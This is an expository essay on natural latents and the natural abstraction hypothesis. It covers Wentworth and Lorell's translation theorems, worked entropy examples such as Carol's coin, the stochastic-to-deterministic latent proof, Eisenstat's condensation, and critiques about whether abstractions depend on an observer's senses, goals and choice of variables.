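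Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate.

### The set-up

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. These might be the states of two distant regions, or of one region at two times. Alice's model contains a latent Λ_A and Bob's contains a latent Λ_B, and either latent may combine many variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂, and that each latent is a mediator, meaning the observables are independent given that latent. When mediation holds only approximately, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the observables still share given the latent.

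A latent Λ is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The redundancy errors, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), measure the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

Suppose one person notes the first bird she sees in her garden, and another notes the first bird he sees in a park across town. In summer each of them sees a swallow or a swift, and in winter a redwing or a fieldfare. Either bird reveals the season. The season is also the only connection between the two sightings, so once it is known, neither bird helps to predict the other. The season is therefore an exact natural latent between the sightings.

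### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same observables, X₁ and X₂. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. X₁ and X₂ each carry all the information in Λ′, so they share that information. Because Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, it must contain all the information they share, including Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. The same result, with the same error terms, follows from the ordinary rules for entropy in three steps:

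1. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ splits into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would leave: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁). The second part is at most H(Λ′ | X₁).
2. The first part can only grow if X₂ is added to Λ′, so I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).
3. The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), because X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than X₂ has left.

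Together these give

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The right-hand side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. If all three are zero, Λ′ is exactly a function of Λ. If they are small, knowing Λ leaves little uncertainty about Λ′.

A natural latent Λ is both redundant and a mediator. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is a mediator, it determines every other redundant latent, so it is also the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so they contain the same information even if they label it differently.

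Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of his. The converse also holds. An observable is a trivial mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ has no uncertainty about X₁ left for X₂ to reduce. Bob could therefore use a copy of either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. So Alice can guarantee translation if and only if her latent is natural.

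The second mouse is such a Bob, because its latent is the rustle. The cat is not a function of the rustle, so the first mouse's concept has no translation.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to ensure that their concepts carry over to later theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and contains a natural latent that accounts for everything those parts share. Any later theory that makes the same predictions, and explains all the interactions between the parts with its own latents, must contain enough information to reconstruct the old concept.

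The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain much information that Alice's does not. It also doesn't limit how much computation is needed to recover Alice's latent from Bob's. If Bob's latent were a long message encrypted with a public key, it would determine the original, but Alice might need longer than the age of the universe to recover it. And because Λ_B can stand for all of Bob's latents at once, the theorem does not show whether Alice's concept corresponds to a single item in Bob's mind or is spread across thousands of them.

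### Carol's coin

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error terms with Carol, who has a coin with an unknown bias, or probability of heads. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether most of the flips were heads. Then she does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips.

The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch gives it exactly and the second nearly always gives the same answer. The exception is a coin with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possible biases. For those coins the median has almost one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty over all biases should be roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

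Wentworth and Lorell apply their general bound, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. One of the two errors is zero, so counting each error once halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

This shows that the theorem works, but neither the median nor the bias is a good natural latent. The number of heads in one batch has an entropy of log₂ 1001 = 9.97 bits. Knowing the other batch reduces this to about 6.09 bits, if we approximate the remaining uncertainty as a bell curve, so the two batches share about 3.88 bits. The median accounts for 1 − 0.058 = 0.94 bits of this and leaves 2.94 unexplained, so it fails badly as a mediator. Someone who knows only that most of the flips in the first batch were heads can learn much more about the second batch from the first batch's exact count.

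The bias has the opposite weakness. It is an exact mediator, but one batch gives about 4.38 bits of information about it and two give 4.88, so the second batch adds half a bit. Larger batches do not shrink this gap, because doubling the number of flips reduces the typical error in the estimate by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit whether Carol starts with a thousand flips or a million.

The obvious compromise is to divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and record which one contains the bias.

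| Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, first batch (bits) | Redundancy error, second batch (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of the first batch | 2.94 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Bias, rounded to 4 intervals | 2.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Bias, rounded to 16 intervals | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 0 | 6.09 |
| Exact bias | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |

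The constant and the copied count are useful for comparison because latents like them always exist. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a constant is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂), while a copy of one observable is a perfect mediator and has a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂) or H(X₂ | X₁). Finding a latent is therefore an achievement only if its errors are smaller than the smallest of these three quantities. When the bias is divided into sixteen intervals, its errors add up to about 1.6 bits, well below 3.88, so it does capture something real.

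The choice of sixteen intervals is arbitrary, however, and so is where they begin. If Bob shifts all his boundaries by half an interval, his latent has about the same errors as Alice's, but knowing her interval still leaves one bit of uncertainty about his. The theorem's bound allows this much disagreement when the total error is 1.6 bits. This is a small example of the worry about discreteness.

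The cat's side comes much closer to being a natural latent than a continuous quantity does, because the cat has only two possible positions. More data soon settles which of a few separate possibilities is true, but it never determines a continuous quantity exactly. A group of nine independent signals leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the cat's side, so if the observables are two such groups, the side is an almost perfect natural latent between them.

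### When natural latents exist

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and often none does. Exact redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation then requires the observables to be independent given this shared value. The birds satisfy both requirements. But if a swallow ever stays for the winter, the garden bird no longer reveals the season with certainty, so there is no exact natural latent.

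A single rustle and a single alarm call have no exact natural latent either. All four combinations of sides occur, so only a constant can be computed exactly from either signal alone, and the two signals are not independent given a constant. The constant's error is 0.32 bits, less than the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the cat that a single signal leaves, and "cat" becomes a worthwhile latent only for groups of signals.

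Wentworth and Lorell do the same with a die of unknown bias. Treating each of a thousand rolls as a separate observable gives poor results, because their error bound grows with the number of observables. Splitting the rolls into two groups of 500 gives a much better bound. So whether a good natural latent exists depends on how someone divides the world into observables, as well as on the world itself.

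Their main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. The observables are the detailed states of chunks of gas some distance apart, each containing very many molecules. Any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so all the chunks nearly agree on it. This near-agreement is an approximate deterministic constraint. Chaos scrambles all other information about the chunks, so they are nearly independent given the temperature.

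The temperature is continuous, so, like Carol's bias, it can be redundant only if it is rounded. A chunk of 10²⁰ atoms determines the temperature to about one part in ten billion. If Alice rounds to a thousandth of a degree, the chunks still share more than ten bits of information beyond the rounded value. This is a large mediation error even though no engineer would need those digits, because an error in bits measures how much information a latent leaves out, regardless of whether that information matters to anybody.

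Natural latents do work for the system of one fast-flipping and one slow-flipping bit, where the telephone theorem gave nothing worth keeping. If X₁ is the starting state, X₂ is the state ten steps later, and the latent is the slow bit's starting value, then X₂ leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and the fast bit adds a mediation error of 0.008 bits. The total error is about 0.09 bits, compared with 0.93 bits of information shared between the two states, so the slow bit is a good natural latent at this distance. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern as timescale separation, in which, over some period, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same and the rest gets thoroughly mixed.

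### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observables, though they may disagree about everything else. The theorem assumes that this agreement is exact, and its error terms cover only mediation and redundancy. This assumption suits two agents who have both seen unlimited data better than it suits embedded agents. Emmy and her neighbour have each seen a different small part of the world, so they may assign quite different probabilities to rain tomorrow while meaning the same thing by "rain".

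Real minds are also not ideal Bayesians, but *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's work, argues that a probabilistic model can describe a mind well even if the mind contains no explicit probabilities. An *E. coli* bacterium presumably does no deep causal reasoning, but evolution has fitted its behaviour to its surroundings as if the bacterium had a model of them. The introduction also stresses that latents belong to an environment. Newly arrived aliens would not already have the concepts that are natural on Earth, though they might acquire some of them after observing it with senses similar to ours.

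Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂, which different senses and purposes may prevent.

The strictest assumption is that Bob's latent explains all the dependence between the observables. Its mediation error enters directly into the bound on H(Λ_A | Λ_B), and a limited mind may well leave some dependence unexplained. Suppose Bob remembers only whether most of Carol's flips were heads. His mediation error is 2.94 bits, while the bias in sixteen intervals has an entropy of only 4 bits, so the bound is compatible with his knowing almost nothing about the bias. His memory actually gives him roughly one bit of information about it. Remembering only the majority is not a mistake if Bob never needs more. The theorem is about agents who try to capture everything the two observables share, and whether useful agents have to do that is a separate question.

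The "only if" half of the result also has a weakness, because it relies on a Bob who uses a raw copy of one observable as his latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it holds "absent further constraints". If real minds never use such latents, perhaps because raw copies take up too much memory, then concepts that are not natural latents might also be guaranteed to translate.

They argue informally that minds will tend to use natural latents where these exist. A system that has to predict one observable from another through a narrow channel should send the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent. A system that has to cope with the loss of any one input should rely on redundant information, and the natural latent is also the largest variable of that kind. This argument is plausible, but it is about which minds succeed, and the theorem does not establish it.

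### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Until 2024, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that, once one observable is known, the other has nothing to add about the latent:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0

A latent that satisfies this and mediation is a stochastic natural latent. One that either observable actually determines is a deterministic natural latent.

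The difference matters for translation. Suppose Alice's latent is the season together with the result of a private coin toss. Neither bird reveals anything about the toss, so the stochastic conditions hold exactly, but Bob cannot determine the result from his own latent. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, an earlier version of the argument about Alice and Bob, could therefore show only that her latent was a "stochastic function" of his, meaning that his latent fixed the probabilities of its values. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) introduced the stricter conditions, which give the cleaner results above.

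The stricter version would be less useful if it applied to far fewer systems, but Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. In April 2025, their *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof. A reader there described a coin with its bias printed on a label. After 200 flips the full label is still uncertain, so at best it is a stochastic natural latent. Its first binary digit, which shows whether the coin favours heads, is close to a deterministic one.

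That August they published a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". A reader illustrated the claim with two things that depend on the temperature: whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and whether skin has goose pimples. The temperature is a stochastic latent, because neither sign reveals it exactly. The deterministic latent would be something like whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. Another reader noted that this works only if goose pimples appear in about the same range.

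Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof. The theorems about translation were unaffected because they assume deterministic redundancy, but it was again unclear how widely they apply. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the best deterministic and stochastic latents in several families of distributions. The error of the best deterministic latent never seemed to be more than about twice that of the best stochastic one.

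A year later Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, announced a new proof. It states that for any distribution over two finite observables there is a function Γ of them such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

with C = 1771. Lorell produced the proof over about a month with the help of large language models, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He published no version in prose and did not try to explain where the number 1771 comes from. One reader had formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, and confirmed that the proof also establishes that version. There is thus good reason to believe the theorem, but so far it has given people little insight into why it is true.

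In the comments on *Redux*, readers soon reported Lean proofs that lower C to 698 and then to 96. They also reported that C cannot be less than 1.948, and gave a version of the result for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

They also found that a stronger version is false. A deterministic latent cannot always match the stochastic one's mediation error while keeping its redundancy error to only a few times as much. In the example of the rustle and the alarm call, a stochastic latent can reveal the side of the rustle one time in a hundred, at random, and otherwise reveal nothing. Its mediation error is 1% lower than a constant's, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.0068 bits. A deterministic latent cannot reveal something occasionally and at random, so to have less mediation error than a constant, it must have redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits, a hundred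 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals the rustle more rarely.

The theorem is more useful when C is smaller. With C = 96, it guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below one bit only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about a hundredth of a bit. The exact bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, although a constant latent already achieves 3.88 bits. Rounding the bias to sixteen intervals achieves about 1.6 bits, in line with the factor of two that numerical searches suggest. Proving the theorem with C that small would make it useful for ordinary, imprecise concepts.

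### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that has to account for everything its observables share. Many situations have shared information at several levels, and Sam Eisenstat has developed a rival theory, called condensation, for these cases.

Suppose four friends on holiday each send home a postcard, two from Paris and two from Rome. Each card reveals the season, whether it is wet or dry in that city, and whether the writer is enjoying the food. Each of these is a separate bit, with both values equally likely. The season is redundant across all four cards, but it is not a mediator, because the two cards from Paris also share the Paris weather. The season together with the weather in both cities is a mediator, but a card from Rome doesn't reveal the weather in Paris. So there is no exact natural latent over the four cards, even though their structure is obvious.

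Condensation allows one latent for each group of observables. Here the season belongs to all four cards, the weather in each city belongs to two, and each writer's opinion of the food belongs to one. *A Summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains how the theory scores such a model. The score for any set of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting only the uncertainty left in each latent once the latents above it are known. This total is never less than the entropy of the observables, and the condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set. One postcard contains three bits, and the three latents that contribute to it also total three bits, so the score for that card is perfect. If a model kept all seven bits in a single latent, the total for one card would be seven bits.

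Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, contrasts condensation with Shannon's information theory, which covers how to encode information when all of it must be encoded. Even the shortest possible compressed file may have to be unpacked in full to answer one small question, whereas a condensed description keeps its parts separate, so most questions can be answered using only a few of them.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem says that if two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observables, then each latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with all the latents above that one. For example, Alice may have latents for the season and for whether Paris is wet or dry. Bob may have latents for the season and for whether Paris has the weather he considers proper to the season, dry in summer and wet in winter. Both models are perfect condensations. Each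 agent can work out the other's second latent from their own two latents, but not from their own second latent alone. The theorem guarantees that they agree about the season, and about the season and weather together, but allows them to divide the information differently.

The theories of natural latents and condensation are closely related. Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent gives a simple condensation, with one latent for the whole group and up to twice the error. Conversely, a good condensation gives a weak natural latent for any group of observables, meaning a mediator that can be recovered from the observables when any one of them is missing. If there is no further structure within the group, the latent is natural in the usual, stricter sense. The agreement theorem for natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's.

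Condensation still depends on redundancy, because it is perfect only if each observable is enough to work out every latent that contributes to it. Gillen and Chiang give the example of 36 points scattered in four clusters, which form two larger groups. Latents for the positions of the groups and clusters score well but not perfectly, because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

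Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect cases, but he acknowledges that it leaves much undone. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions loose enough to hold in interesting systems but strict enough to make the latents nearly unique. His strongest proposal gives a one-to-one match between two agents' latents, but only if the groups of observables that the latents belong to are very different from one another. Without that condition, each latent in one model is a function of a small set of latents in the other.

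He illustrates the weaker result with a random walk, in which a point moves up or down by one unit at each step. To summarise the path, an agent can record the point's height at the midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Another agent can cut the path at slightly different places. The two summaries are equally good. No record in one matches a single record in the other, but a few records from one are usually enough to estimate any record in the other.

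Trees raise the same difficulty. One latent might describe a tree's position and overall shape, and others its individual branches. These levels separate cleanly if the tree is much larger than its branches, because a view that misses a branch still shows the shape of the tree, but not if there is detail at every scale in between. Eisenstat suspects that many natural examples, including the colours at different points of a visual scene, do not satisfy even a more flexible form of his strongest condition.

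## Do abstractions depend on the observer's senses, goals and choice of variables?

The theorems about translation assume that Alice and Bob have divided the world into the same observables. Agents with different senses, goals or coordinates might divide it differently. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that the abstractions a mind uses depend more on these factors than on the world itself.

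### Senses

A box of gas can be in a vast number of exact states, or microstates. Microstates with the same pressure can be grouped into a macrostate. In a conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto imagined an observer who cares only where one particular molecule is. This observer would prefer to group the microstates by that molecule's position, because knowing the pressure doesn't help locate it. So Soto suspected that pressure is a useful concept only for beings that care about large-scale patterns.

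Wentworth replied that observers can't group the microstates however they like, because their instruments limit what they can distinguish. They can only choose how many of those distinctions to ignore. As in Soares's example of the numbered particle, because of chaos, nothing they observe predicts the molecule's later position better than pressure, volume and temperature, so even someone who cares only about the molecule should track those three. The exception is someone who cares about something wholly unpredictable, such as the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position, for whom no abstraction is useful.

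Soto concluded that natural abstractions still depend on the observer's senses, since other instruments would make other distinctions, and Wentworth agreed. The degree of dependence varies by system. On Wentworth's billiard table, where each collision doubles the uncertainty, instruments a thousand times as precise extend a prediction by only about ten collisions. An air molecule collides ten times in a few billionths of a second, and each collision more than doubles the uncertainty, so observers with very different instruments all end up with pressure, volume and temperature. A hard disk's magnetic pattern, by contrast, stays the same for years, so an observer who can detect magnetism finds trillions of stable bits where another finds a metal disc with a mass and a temperature.

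The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* compares two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, and argues that only the first would form the concept "blue". Wentworth answered in the comments that minds with different senses can still converge on the same concepts, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people could build detectors. A system with a black-and-white camera could measure colour by photographing a scene through red, green and blue filters. Another reader mentioned deafblind people who learn to speak by touch.

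These replies work for minds that can build instruments, or find a substitute for a missing sense, and have a reason to do so. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that greater capability would remove the differences in how species represent the world. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense, understand and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. Bosch and colleagues are inclined to think that a bee with a bigger brain and more data wouldn't represent the world as people do, because it would still have a bee's body and needs.

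### Goals

Agents with the same senses may want different things. The essay illustrates this with a game on a 6×6 board of pixels, each initially black or white at random. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. Player A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4×4 square. Both must play using a short program, which rules out a separate rule for each pixel. A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "rim" and "inner square".

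A's and B's concepts are statistically independent. Each half of the board contains ten rim pixels and eight inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. But both players have to keep track of rows and columns to move the cursor, and all four concepts are easy to define in those terms, so A could learn what "rim" means very quickly. Agents with different goals can thus share a vocabulary because they pursue those goals by the same means.

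The board's pixels start out independent, so their only natural latent is a constant, which gives no reason to prefer either player's concepts. One reader argued that "top half" and "rim" therefore belong to the players' goals and not to their environment, then suggested putting both players on the same board. They want the same colour for 18 of the pixels and opposite colours for the other 18, so each player benefits from predicting the other's moves. A can now use "rim" to predict B's moves, because B's behaviour is part of A's environment. Similarly, the behaviour of Emmy's neighbour is part of Emmy's environment.

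Wentworth replied to Soto that some goals reward general intelligence. In a board game that reveals its winning condition only near the end, a player can still gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, which will help under almost any condition. An agent in such a situation benefits from tracking many abstractions and learning new ones quickly. Wentworth claims that people are general in this sense, and that they could learn basically any natural abstraction if they needed it.

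Another reader of the conversation objected that this treats two different abilities as one. A general mind may be able to form any natural abstraction by studying the thing it describes. Working out which abstraction another agent is using can be much harder, because the learner doesn't know the other agent's goal and may lack the simpler concepts the abstraction depends on. Honeybees, for example, dance to tell one another where flowers are. People already had the concepts of distance, direction and food, but *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that they still needed years of study to understand the dance.

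The same reader doubted that anyone except a religious Jew would naturally come up with the concept of a kosher animal, though anyone who needs to predict what an observant neighbour will buy can learn it. The reply about shared means therefore holds for much of what agents know about the world. But concepts that serve an unusual final goal may arise naturally only in agents who have that goal, and others have to learn them by studying those agents.

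Soto also had a more general objection to calling an abstraction natural if it helps with a great many goals. Soto argued that for any way of grouping the states of a system, someone can construct just as many other groupings that it helps to predict. For example, four equally likely states can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and knowing which pair the system is in under one division gives no information about the other two. If all three divisions matter equally, none is more useful than another.

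The passage of time alone doesn't break this symmetry. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, every yes-or-no question about a gas tomorrow is equivalent to exactly one question about the gas today. For energy, which is conserved, today's question is simple. For most other quantities, chaos makes it too intricate to answer with any instrument of limited precision. Energy's special status therefore depends partly on the limits of observers.

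### Coordinates

Suppose a coin toss decides whether two equally heavy particles both go to a point one metre left of a mark or both go to a point one metre right of it. Each particle misses the point by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten centimetres. The position of either particle almost certainly reveals the side, and once the side is known, the two positions are independent. The side is therefore a nearly perfect natural latent, containing one bit of information.

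A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. This description contains the same information, because each description determines the other. But the centre of mass depends on the side and the average of the two errors, while the separation depends only on the difference between the errors. The average and the difference of two such errors are independent, so the new variables share no information and the only natural latent between them is a constant.

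Chan, Lang and Jenner used a similar pair of particles to argue that Wentworth's definitions depend on the choice of variables. Merging two variables into one also changes which abstractions the definitions identify, because it hides the information the two variables shared.

Wentworth replied that the universe itself strongly favours one way of dividing it up, because causes act locally. A variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space makes little sense, and an evolving creature's senses won't usually deliver such mixtures. This still leaves open how to describe each patch, but that choice makes no difference. For any reversible relabellings g and h of the individual variables,

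I(g(X₁); h(X₂)) = I(X₁; X₂)

The centre of mass and the separation are not relabellings of this kind, because each of them combines both particles.

A former student of the physicist Wojciech Zurek commented that Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism faces the same problem and deals with it in a similar way. The theory tries to explain why observers agree about the classical properties of objects that obey quantum mechanics. When light scatters off a chair, a huge number of photons each carry away some information about where the chair is, so many people can intercept different photons and agree on its position without disturbing it. The commenter used redundant records like these to identify the separate "branches" of a quantum state that behave classically. His definition also needed preferred variables, which he based on spatial locality. The branches should stay the same under transformations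 that act on each patch of space separately, but not under transformations that mix the patches.

This precedent shows that locality is a reasonable starting point, but not that it is enough. Jenner was tentatively sceptical that every reasonable description splits into local pieces. For example, he thought it perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. He also pointed out that a series of transformations, each involving only a few neighbouring variables, can combine into one that mixes many variables.

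Jenner's example is a weaker objection if locality restricts only the variables used to look for abstractions. A large sample of the particles in a solid body gives a good estimate of its centre of mass, so a search that starts from local positions could find the centre of mass as an abstraction. A physicist could then use it as a coordinate. His point about combined transformations is harder to answer, because "local" then needs a precise limit, and nobody in the exchange gave one.

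Locality also doesn't determine the size of the patches. If a single patch contains both particles, they count as one observable, and the side can no longer be redundant between them. Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, notes a related gap in physics. To explain how quantum systems come to look classical, physicists have to divide the world into a system and its environment, but the basic equations don't specify how. Stakenborg grants that the choice is usually obvious for large objects on Earth. So for chairs and trees, locality probably provides most of what Wentworth needs.

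### Encoding

A permutation relabels a variable's possible values one-to-one, so no information is lost. A permutation f is one-way if f(x) is easy to compute from x but x is practically impossible to recover from f(x). Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of cryptography relies on functions that seem to behave like them. Chan, Lang and Jenner use them to show that information theory leaves out how hard it is to compute one variable from another. Since f(X) determines X, the mutual information I(X; f(X)) equals H(X), its maximum, so X and f(X) are equivalent by this measure.

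Suppose X is a random string of 256 bits. Alice sees X, and Bob sees f(X), where f is a one-to-one function that is impractical to invert. X satisfies both conditions for a natural latent exactly, because either observation determines X and the two observations are independent given X. But Bob can't recover X in practice, so f(X) looks like noise to him.

Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism and said in 2023 that how minds represent abstractions had become his main topic. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, and suspect that much of the existing theory might carry over to it. They also note that Chris Olah's version of the universality hypothesis for neural networks avoids the problem because it concerns the circuits that compute things as well as the information they carry. One of their readers wanted more use of learning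 theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs to acquire a concept.

A defender could add that minds don't usually encrypt their own concepts. If Bob uses the concept "apple" to decide what to buy, some part of Bob must be able to read it with a reasonable amount of computation, and Alice could in principle copy that part. But Alice may find it very hard to locate that part, even if running it takes Bob little computation. The objection therefore still applies to the theorems, though the hypothesis itself may be true of minds that evolved or learned.

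### Which minds count as "most minds"

*Abstractions are not Natural* generalizes from these cases, arguing that for any abstraction, someone can design a mind that lacks it by changing the mind's senses, resources or goals. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis might exclude such minds as too unusual and apply it only to minds with similar senses, environments, resources and goals. But the hypothesis then comes close to what the essay calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that systems form the same abstractions if they are exactly alike.

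Wentworth accepted only one of these restrictions, that the minds must share most of their environment. He said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that minds with different goals and resources fail to converge, provided their circumstances reward fairly general capabilities and they acquire those capabilities. He expected narrower minds to use different subsets of the same discrete set of abstractions, rather than a continuous range.

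Wentworth also explained why a capable mind wouldn't do without natural abstractions. It could reason correctly at a lower level, but this would take enormous amounts of computation or data. It could use abstractions that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. He thinks reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct.

In the pixel game, a program that treats every pixel separately needs 72 rules, one for each pixel in each colour, while a program with the concept "top half" needs about four. On a board of a thousand by a thousand pixels, the first program needs two million rules and the second still needs about four. But "top half" saves this many rules only for a player with A's goal. Needing fewer rules explains why limited minds use abstractions, but we need a further argument to show that the same abstractions reduce the number of rules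 for everybody.

The word "most" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, so one reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted to replace it with a definite class, such as animal brains and artificial neural networks. Wentworth's condition about general capabilities has a similar problem, because a defender can always say that two minds that disagree aren't general enough yet. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide how to measure generality before comparing the minds' concepts.

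Altair suggested measuring how quickly abstractions change as goals change. The hypothesis would hold in a useful sense if small changes in a mind's utility function barely affected its abstractions, and only an extremely different utility function changed them a lot. Some strange minds could then have strange concepts without making the hypothesis empty. This measurement would require a way to calculate the distance between two utility functions and between two sets of abstractions, and Altair's essay cites no work that provides either.

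Charlie Steiner questions whether minds will learn even the abstractions that suit them. He distinguishes abstractions that many agents would find useful from vital ones, without which an agent can't complete certain tasks. An efficient learner can skip an abstraction that is merely useful. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. Storing those properties once, apart from the details of any particular dog, saves effort for a mind that meets many dogs, but a mind that will only ever deal with one dog has no reason to do so.

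A learner may also replace two natural abstractions with a mixture. Suppose it has room for only one number and has to predict when a gear's bearing will fail, which depends on the gear's speed multiplied by its temperature. It should store only the product. If it has to predict many things that depend on different mixtures of the two, it needs to store two numbers. Speed and temperature would do, but so would any two mixtures from which both can be computed. The learner therefore needs another reason to store speed and temperature themselves. One possibility is that events often change one without changing the other, so a learner that stores them separately has less to update.

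Wentworth replied to Steiner that his own definition, based on distributed systems shaped by local selection, falls between "useful" and "vital". It is stronger than usefulness because local selection can't reach every useful structure, but it doesn't require that a task be impossible without the abstraction. The reply clarifies what the hypothesis claims, but gives no reason to think that such systems will usually use the abstractions available to them. We can settle Steiner's point only by examining what minds learn.

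### Reduction in physics

Stakenborg argues that even in the gas, Wentworth's best example, the abstractions depend on physicists' choices. *An Ontology of Representations* compares the hypothesis to two older positions in the philosophy of science. Convergent realists believe that scientific theories are approaching a single true account of a world that exists independently of minds. Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's, using "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. In Stakenborg's view, natural latents serve as the bridge laws, so the hypothesis faces the objections to both positions.

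One of these objections, from Stakenborg, is that entropy is not uniquely defined. In statistical mechanics, the entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates it contains. Positions and velocities are continuous, so physicists have to divide them into small cells before they can count microstates, and Stakenborg argues that the size of these cells is arbitrary.

Cell size matters less than this suggests. If an ideal gas of N molecules expands to twice its volume at the same temperature, the number of cells available to each molecule doubles, so the entropy rises by N bits whatever the size of the cells.

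The choice of macrostates matters more. Suppose a box has one isotope of neon on the left of a partition and the same amount of another on the right, and someone removes the partition so that the isotopes mix. The entropy rises by one bit per atom for a physicist who can tell the isotopes apart and stays the same for one who can't, and both are right. The first physicist could have used the mixing to do work, such as lifting a weight, with a membrane that lets only one isotope through. The second has no way to do this. So the macrostates of a gas depend on what observers can distinguish, as Wentworth had conceded to Soto.

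Another objection is that temperature has no single basis at the lower level. In a gas of molecules, it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of their motion. But a gas of photons has a temperature too, and photons have no mass, so Stakenborg asks what temperature could be a latent of. The definition of a natural latent concerns only how the parts of one system are related, so the mechanism can differ between systems. In a box of radiation at equilibrium, any large region reveals the temperature of the others, just as in a box of molecules.

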